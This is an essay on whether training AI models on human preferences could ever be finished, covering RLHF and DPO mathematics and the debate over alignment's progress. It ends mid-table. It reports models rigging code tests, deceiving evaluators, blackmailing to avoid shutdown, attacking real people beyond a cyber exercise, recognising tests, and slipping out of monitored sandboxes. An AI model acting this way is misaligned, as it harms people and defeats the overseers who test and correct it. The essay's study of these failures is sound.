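# Whether aligning AI models to human preferences could ever be finished

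## How models are trained on human preferences and what finishing would mean

Preference alignment means training an AI model to behave as people want, using their judgements, or rules drawn from those judgements, as the target. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do this for the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and revise the result several times a year. Whether the work could ever be finished depends partly on what the training does and partly on what counts as finished.

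A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage gives it most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond like an assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of office in two sentences and stops.

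Developers call this further training post-training, and preferences are only one part of it. Models also learn by imitating example answers, and in mathematics or programming a developer can often reward correct answers directly because a program can check them. Developers rely on people's preferences for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a reply to a frightened user was kind enough or whether a refusal was prudish.

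Training on human preferences came from research on game-playing agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward that its environment supplies. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) replaced that reward with a human overseer's comparisons of short segments of the program's behaviour. The program had to behave in ways the overseer preferred while asking for as few comparisons as possible. This approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when applied to language models.

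### From one choice to a trained model

In another of Lambert's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The model produces two replies. One is blunt advice to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other begins with sympathy, then suggests a single run-through and gives the user permission to rest. An annotator, a person who compares replies like these, usually for pay, picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data.

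Annotators may answer on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which reply won. Comparison suits the task because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But Lambert points out that the winning answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

A single choice provides very little information, and no company could ask a person about every answer its model will give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number predicting how much people would like the answer. For InstructGPT, whose training method became the early standard, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to roughly 100,000 prompts.

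What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. With $r_A$ for the score of the warm reply and $r_B$ for the score of the blunt one, it reads:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, as Lambert notes, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. For a gap of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

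Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by reducing a penalty of $-\log P$ on each choice. Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply 1 point higher than the blunt one. If the annotator chose the warm reply, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores change little. If the annotator chose the blunt reply, the penalty is 1.31 and the adjustment brings the two scores closer together.

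*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the underlying assumption that a hidden reward function generates the choices. Under this assumption, disagreement is noise. A 73–27 split produces the same score gap of 1 whether every annotator wavers a little or 73 in 100 firmly want sympathy and 27 firmly want bluntness. When annotators really disagree, the fitted scores give roughly the same ranking as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank across voters.

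In the last step the language model itself changes. It writes answers to another batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

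Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ is an answer the model writes, $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. Training aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the penalty for that answer is 0.23 points.

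Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a language model when it moves away from its starting version during training. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model may produce the same high-scoring answer repeatedly. Training too hard for a high score leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure gets worse.

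For a fixed reward model and a fixed $\beta$, this problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, the ratio of its probability to the blunt reply's is multiplied by 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. So the optimisation can be finished, at least in theory. The doubts about finishing concern its inputs, especially whose choices $r$ summarises and whether those people would choose the same way next year.

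Because the exact solution gives the best model for a given reward, one can also work back from a model to the reward it implies. For any answer, that reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term takes a great deal of computation, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this result to develop direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and as well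 or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO keeps the same objective and the Bradley–Terry assumption that human choices are noisy readings of one hidden score, so anyone who doubts that assumption has as much reason to doubt DPO as standard RLHF.

Companies repeat both methods. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own style of writing. Comparisons of last year's answers are therefore less useful for training this year's model. Meta went through 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, and a smaller contract with a data vendor can cost around $500,000 for about six weeks of deliveries. Some of the repetition in preference alignment comes from these changes in the models, so it would continue even if everyone agreed and nobody changed their mind.

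### Written rules and AI judges

Human annotators are no longer the only source of preference judgements. A developer can also give an AI model written criteria and have it compare the answers, at far lower cost. According to Lambert, it is unknown how human and AI judgements are balanced in training the latest models.

One source of the criteria is a behaviour specification, a company's written statement of how its models should behave. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude directly in training, to create synthetic data and to rank responses. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it centres on a chain of command, in which each rule and instruction has a level of authority and the model should follow the higher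 one when two conflict. For example, a request for help with making a bomb conflicts with a hard rule that no user or developer can override. A request for a comic insult conflicts only with a default against abuse, which a user can generally override.

With a specification, human preferences enter training through a text instead of thousands of separate choices. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written the company's specification, with comments from many more and some feedback from the public. The text may misstate what people want, and the model may depart from the text, so there are now two gaps instead of one. OpenAI acknowledges the second gap. It usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training also sometimes teaches the opposite of what the text says, never covers every situation, and can produce right answers for reasons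 that don't carry over to new cases. The first gap is harder to measure, because testing whether a model follows the document doesn't show whether the document matches what people want.

### A different worry: models with goals of their own

Much writing on "the alignment problem" is about a different danger. In *How do we solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes AI agents that are far more capable than people and that ignore instructions, resist correction or shutdown, and acquire resources nobody gave them. Because power helps with almost any goal, agents with different motives might all have reason to seek it. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in such ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to.

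Preference alignment can fail without a model seeking power. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model was sycophantic, telling users what pleased them instead of what was true or good for them. Conversely, a model might satisfy every annotator and still have goals that its training never revealed. An AI can also violate a great many people's preferences without going rogue, by obeying one person. In one of Carlsmith's cases, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army, and it invades a neighbour as the dictator intended.

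One of the two problems can therefore be closer to being solved than the other. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but the larger problem unsolved. The problems do overlap in one way, because if a model deceived its testers, their results would no longer be reliable evidence that it behaves as people want.

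### Four senses of "finished"

People can mean at least four things when they ask whether alignment could be finished, and an argument that rules out one of them may not rule out the others.

The most demanding standard for finishing is a *fixed target reached*. On this standard, there is a definite fact about how models should behave, the model behaves that way, and nobody has to change it again. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, lists what a "once-and-for-all solution" would need: a mathematical theory of what alignment is, an adequate process for eliciting people's values, training techniques that produce full alignment, and formal proof that a given system has it. He offers these as things to look for and says he does not know whether such a solution is possible. For a model of GPT-3's size, with 175 billion parameters, the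 theorem to be proved would alone fill at least 175 gigabytes, and the values in it would probably come from another neural network with its own faults. Carlsmith describes a related standard, "complete alignment", on which AI systems fully share the values people would endorse at the limit of reflection. He sets it aside because he doubts that anyone needs it to get the main benefits of very capable AI.

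Leike's process for eliciting values bears most directly on preferences. The practice then was to hire people on the internet to rank answers, with some reweighting by demographic group on sensitive topics. He called it "just slightly better than the laziest thing we could do". He says an acceptable process would include people of every culture and income level, give each person equal power over the outcome, protect minority views that matter greatly to the minority, and be independent of any single company or country. It would also have to be open to inspection, simple enough for most people to understand, and quick enough not to take decades. Leike accepts that there may be no process that meets all these requirements. He compares this with Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions at once, and observes that voting is still worth doing.

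Leike also writes that the process must adapt, because human values change and locking in those of the early twenty-first century would likely be catastrophic. This requirement fits poorly with the rest of his sketch. A once-and-for-all solution that has to keep up with changing values is closer to *tracking*, where a settled method follows a moving target with small error, than to reaching a fixed target. The procedure for gathering preferences and training on them would be finished, but the gathering would go on, much as a country can settle how to run a census and still has to hold one every ten years. Whether the error stays small depends on how quickly preferences change compared with how quickly developers can measure them and retrain.

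*Correctable behaviour* is a weaker standard. A model may still have faults, as long as people notice and correct them before they do great harm. Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem is similarly modest, although it concerns rogue AI rather than preferences. He counts the problem as solved if people avoid losing control to rogue AIs, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, build superintelligent agents, and can safely draw out those agents' main useful abilities. If people never built such agents, he would say they had avoided the problem, and if they built them but could safely use them only for restricted tasks, he would say they had handled it. The definition doesn't require perfect motives or permanent safety. Carlsmith thinks people who seek that sort of finality are trying to "grip too hard" on the future. He does assume that AIs will accept correction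 and help to keep their successors correctable.

Applied to preferences, this standard allows a chatbot to flatter people, provided that someone notices the flattery and retraining removes it. Its weak point is detection, because a fault remains if annotators like it or testers cannot recognise it as a fault.

In the remaining sense, *handover*, people stop doing the work because AI systems do it. OpenAI announced this plan in 2023. According to *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would work out how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest. Leike later moved to Anthropic and kept the goal. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues that people need a model that is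 as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust to do it well, rather than needing to align superintelligence themselves.

Handing the research over to AIs would end humans' part in it, but it is less clear that doing so could end their part in preference alignment. In 2022 Leike considered having a capable, aligned AI work out what an ideal worldwide consultation would conclude, which would be far cheaper than holding one. He expected most people would not accept the result as legitimate, and concluded that talking to people from every part of humanity had to remain part of the process. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes between getting expert help from AIs and a wholesale "hand-off" of human agency, and solving the problem in his sense would not require such a hand-off.

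There are three main views on whether alignment can be finished. Leike sees it as an engineering problem nearing a solution, since simple interventions have sharply reduced misbehaviour in current models and AI researchers may soon be able to take on the hard part that remains. Others think it can never be finished because, as Lambert puts it, nobody will ever completely achieve an accurate model of human preferences. The third view is that the method can be finished but the target will need upkeep. This is close to how OpenAI treats its Model Spec, which it wants to be able to revise without creating "an unstable moving target".

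## The view that this is an engineering problem nearing a solution

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year deadline for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI called the task "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and committed to it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It argued that RLHF would not be enough because the method relies on people judging what a model has done, and people would not be able to judge systems far smarter than they are.

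OpenAI planned to run its AI alignment researcher on vast amounts of computing power. To align it first, the team would have other AI systems help people evaluate its work, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI's definition of solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the solution worked.

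The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that the deadline was mid-2027, which has not yet passed. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and in January 2026 he argued that the problem, though unsolved, increasingly looks solvable.

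### What improved during 2025

Leike begins his case in *Alignment is not solved* with a fear that did not come true. He worried that developers' growing reliance on reinforcement learning would produce models that secretly pursued their own goals. Early on, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most models of that generation would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he now says did not age well.

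His evidence for the turnaround comes mostly from automated auditing, which uses three models. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or an imminent shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor talks to the tested model and tries to get it to misbehave. It can follow up on whatever the tested model does, which a fixed list of questions can't do. A third model then judges the exchange.

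By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

Leike calls auditing the best measure available, but very imperfect. One weakness is that Anthropic uses the results to decide what to fix in training, so the measure is open to over-optimisation. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Leike would presumably answer that fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions all moved in the same direction as the audits.

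Leike's most striking result concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful, such as blackmail, to reach its goal or avoid replacement. Anthropic treated it with ordinary post-training tools: example responses to imitate, some extra prompts for reinforcement learning, and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate fell to "essentially 0" starting with Sonnet 4.5 and was still there as of January 2026. Leike's main lesson from 2025 is that simple interventions like this are very effective. Alignment looks like engineering to him because, when a fault shows up, a small team can make training data to correct it and the next model no longer has it.

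Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on alignment at OpenAI, sees the same trend but is less reassured by it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he writes that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, including compliance with their specifications. But he thinks the stakes are rising faster. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but people give it work in which each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times higher. Barak lists dishonesty, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and vulnerability to adversarial users among the problems nobody has fully solved.

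### Why only steering might remain

Part of the optimism comes from how language models get their knowledge. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that in 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether an AI could ever be made to understand human values. At the time, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about.

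Human writing is full of praise, blame, apology and argument, so a language model has to learn a good deal about what people value to predict it well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says that models trained on such text now understand human values "fairly innately". Anthropic can give Claude written rules about being helpful and harmless only because Claude already has some grasp of what those words mean. If models already have this knowledge, post-training only has to bring out the right behaviour, which would explain why small amounts of data have such large effects.

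Garriga-Alonso adds that developers could recover from a failure. Progress has been smooth and new models are expensive, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before people can correct it. He left his job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

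Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he estimates a 1–5% chance that learning to predict text would by itself cause a catastrophic problem, down from 5–10% two years earlier. He worries more about later training. A model trained on text can play an honest assistant or a convincing villain, and reinforcement learning favours whichever character scores well. Hubinger thinks the blackmailing models of 2025 were imitating misaligned AIs from fiction, which are easy to spot. A more capable model could instead behave as it predicts a real misaligned superintelligence would, and it would hide its motives better.

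He worries about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Money, influence and survival help with almost any such task, so the training would reward models for seeking them. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem. He still considers it his most serious concern, and says developers had not yet done enough of this training to find out.

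A model's understanding of values also didn't prevent a serious failure in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5, with the model's cyber safeguards off and access to the real internet, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it tried to attack people outside the exercise through the software they maintained.

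Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. Because the model could recognise the harm when asked, teaching it more about human values would not obviously have helped.

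Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second closely resembles the agentic misalignment that had fallen to about zero in Leike's tests. The earlier fix may have worked for blackmail and similar scenarios without carrying over to a hacking exercise. Leike had written in January that there was solid evidence developers could manage such problems while scaling up reinforcement learning. By September, according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing that training to improve safety.

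### Handing the hard part to an AI researcher

Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what their models produce. He doesn't claim that today's methods would work on superintelligence. Once people can't understand the output, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He therefore wants to leave the harder problem to an automated alignment researcher, whose work people could still check because alignment research is their own field. He told Filan that the first version would work out how to align its own successor, rather than superintelligence, and that the successor could then take on more.

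The gain from automation depends on how much work is left for people. If AI does its share almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the new output equals the old output divided by the share left for people. Automating 90% of the work gives ten times the output, and automating 99% gives a hundred times. In 2023 Leike was aiming for 99% or 99.9%.

By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own and reading most of the transcripts. It had been passing the team's research brainstorming interview since Sonnet 3.7. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which is a lot for software but far short of a hundredfold gain. Later models are much stronger, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September,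 rates it well below the company's human researchers and engineers at AI research and development. Later that month, METR (2026) judged, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was unlikely to be able to fully automate that work.

The hardest work to automate is what Leike calls "hard fuzzy tasks", difficult jobs with no clear way to check the result, such as deciding which research question is worth pursuing for the next six months. Anthropic worked on them for much of 2025 and made little progress. Leike isn't sure why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques can't improve performance on them much.

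Alignment research as a whole is one of these tasks, but Leike replies that many parts of it can be measured. One measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which researchers use when a weaker model supervises a stronger one:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak supervision} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 80% when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% when it learns only from the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. An automated researcher can try thousands of training methods and keep those that raise this number. But calculating PGR requires correct answers, so it can only measure progress on tasks where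 somebody already has them. A method that works on those tasks may not work on fuzzy ones.

For the tasks that remain fuzzy, Leike suggests training models on examples of good research taste, letting them try many ideas and filtering the results, and having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. He also points out that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions of taste. That fraction still limits how much automation can speed up the research, because if people keep 5% of the work, it can go at most 20 times faster.

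In a comment below Leike's post, a reader raises a more serious problem. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but copies of one model can share a blind spot. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain flaw one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand, while three copies of a model with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in ten. Replicating a result many times, as Leike proposes, therefore removes chance errors but not shared ones. The commenter adds that research involves fuzzy judgements throughout, down to which graph to plot, so people can't simply separate them out and check them. As models go beyond what people can verify, their judgement will also depend more on preference data, which the commenter considers much less reliable. If so, the automated researcher would inherit the weaknesses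 of the method it is supposed to replace.

Barak's partial answer is that developers can use models to monitor other models, because there has been no very significant scheming or collusion so far. But models can share a blind spot without colluding. Using models from different companies would help more, to the extent that their training differs. Barak also doesn't think current alignment is good enough for AIs to take over alignment research. He expects many rounds of experiments, with AI assisting. He says the world can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies will keep deploying it in higher-stakes settings in the meantime.

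Hubinger calls the automated researcher "a very good plan" but still wants people to work on the hard problems themselves. Automation will come gradually, so people may still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. The automated researcher must also be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on them would struggle to direct the AI or judge its work. In a race between companies, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end.

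Barak and Hubinger disagree about whether alignment methods have already faced the difficult case. Barak thinks models have passed the point where people can supervise them reliably at scale, and he considers it very good news that alignment kept improving afterwards. Hubinger thinks people can still directly review what current models do, so the difficult case hasn't come up. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He puts training away easily detected faults at the steam-engine end and expects developers to manage it. He thinks the whole problem could well be as hard as Apollo, and that results so far give little evidence either way. Apollo was also an engineering project, so he mainly disputes that a solution is near.

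### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Leike thought the effect of this evaluation awareness was minor. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that was causing much of the awareness. The resulting model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised the tests, one would expect it to misbehave more as it became less aware of them. Leike limited the conclusion to Anthropic's models.

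It is harder to be confident about the models of late 2026. Anthropic now has a second model examine the audited model's internal activity and judge whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little or no estimate of whether, or how much, the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

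A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and began some prompts by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without the statement and 53% with it. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, so it may well be better behaved too. An ordinary test score can't distinguish better behaviour from recognition of the test.

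AISI had a similar difficulty with the Mythos 5 incident. Newer models behaved better when researchers replayed it, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI, which also uses auditing agents, says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

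AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest figure so far, from AISI's own testing: in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

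A model that wonders whether it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. If it had the same suspicion in ordinary use, its test behaviour might even be representative. But when 96% of test runs show this suspicion, testers have very few runs without it for comparison. Leike's check on Opus 4.5 worked because Anthropic could make the model less aware of being tested and see what changed.

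Developers could rely less on tests if they could watch models reliably in real use, but AISI's researchers are pessimistic about this too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese report, 45% of Mythos 5.2's actual attempts to escape the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs.

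Hubinger's answer is to look inside the model. He argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but that it is less clear whether it can get better at not thinking about the test while doing so. Anthropic's 43% figure comes from this kind of inspection. It shows that researchers can detect some awareness of being tested inside the model, but they still have to work out what the model would have done without that awareness.

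### How confident the developers are

Anthropic's confidence in its own models fell during the period Leike's argument covers and the months after it. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

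Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the newer rating by arguing that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from much of the remaining misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

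METR reviewed this argument in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and redacted nothing.

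Optimists can fairly say that an outside evaluator, METR, agreed with the rating, but METR's reason for agreeing gives the engineering view little support. If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they become more capable, unless alignment improves too. This is Barak's worry about the stakes. METR's doubts about detection also make it harder to know whether alignment is keeping up.

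### What this would finish, and for whom

Leike's evidence best supports correctable behaviour. Anthropic found faults, trained against them and measured a large improvement within months. The events of 2026 cast more doubt on whether developers will find the next fault in time than on whether they can repair it. AISI discovered Mythos 5's behaviour only after the model had acted against real people. Leike's evidence also partly supports handover, since Claude already does much of the routine research, but people still make the judgements that are hardest to check. None of the evidence shows that developers are close to a fixed target. Leike expects the work to continue, and in 2023 he told Filan that some people should always stay involved.

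The evidence shows very little about whose preferences a model serves. An auditing model checks for blackmail, deception and similar misconduct, which nearly everyone rejects. Specification compliance measures how closely a model follows its own company's document. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators would comfort the panicking student and 27 would answer bluntly. A model could pass every audit with either reply, and a perfect score wouldn't show that the 27 had been treated fairly.

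OpenAI made the same distinction in 2023, when it announced its superalignment project. It hoped to solve the machine-learning problem in four years, and would consult other experts on the separate but related problems of bias, discrimination and broader social concerns. Barak wants models that have good values but obey faithfully and don't "legislate from the bench", which leaves the decisions to whoever writes the rules or gives the instructions. Leike notes that the ease of steering models also has a drawback, because it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that is just as smart and as capable of acting on its own.

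## The view that it can never be finished

Leaving the decisions to whoever writes the rules assumes that someone could, in principle, write the right ones. Several researchers doubt this because they think human preferences are by nature unsuited to be a fixed target, so even a perfect training method would not finish the work of alignment.

The view that alignment can never be finished differs from pessimism about technique, which concerns how to achieve a goal that is already clear. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, an online essay, makes the pessimistic argument. It describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which wants to build a faster successor. Even with this simple goal, the AI can't be sure its successor will share it. If each handover preserves the goal 99% of the time, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 handovers. A commenter replies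 that people don't have to align every possible design and can avoid building the ones that are too messy.

The boldest claim about the target of alignment is that it doesn't exist, because there is no fact about people's preferences that a model could match. A more moderate claim is that the target exists but nobody can fully reach it. The mildest is that developers could reach it but not stay there, because people and circumstances change. Better measurement is useless if there is no target, but it brings developers closer to a target that is only out of reach. If the target moves, they have to keep measuring.

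### Methods made for known rewards

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert asks which of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. This question has no correct answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. The chapter summary from the book's publisher, Manning, concludes that RLHF "will never be a fully solved problem".

The argument goes back to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), which traces RLHF's mathematics to control theory, used by engineers to steer physical systems. An engineer can write down a quantity, such as the energy a machine uses, and look for the behaviour that minimises it. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead, a term from animal psychology, and had its early successes in games, where the rules define winning. The proofs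 that such methods work assume that the environment always behaves the same way and that the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward.

When developers applied reinforcement learning to language models, they replaced the known reward with a learned reward model. In the 2026 lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert describes the result as inheriting reinforcement learning's optimisers without its guarantees. Even the exact solution for a fixed reward model is best only according to the score that model has learned to assign.

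The case for using a single score rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, one number per outcome can represent them, and the person chooses rationally by maximising the expected value of that number. The conditions are:

- completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them;
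- transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that no odds could offset it;
- independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which one the person prefers.

According to Lambert, essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can become intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that training reduces to one number.

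Lambert and colleagues list ten premises behind RLHF. They call four of them assumptions, which are explicit in the underlying theories, and the other six presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them.

| Kind | Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | People have preferences and goals. | Some behavioural economists think "preference" is only a tool for describing habits, duties, social norms and legal limits. |
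| Assumption | Numbers can capture all of them. | People have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's, which makes measurement very hard. |
| Assumption | A higher reward means better behaviour. | One reward function has to stand for many people's conflicting wishes. |
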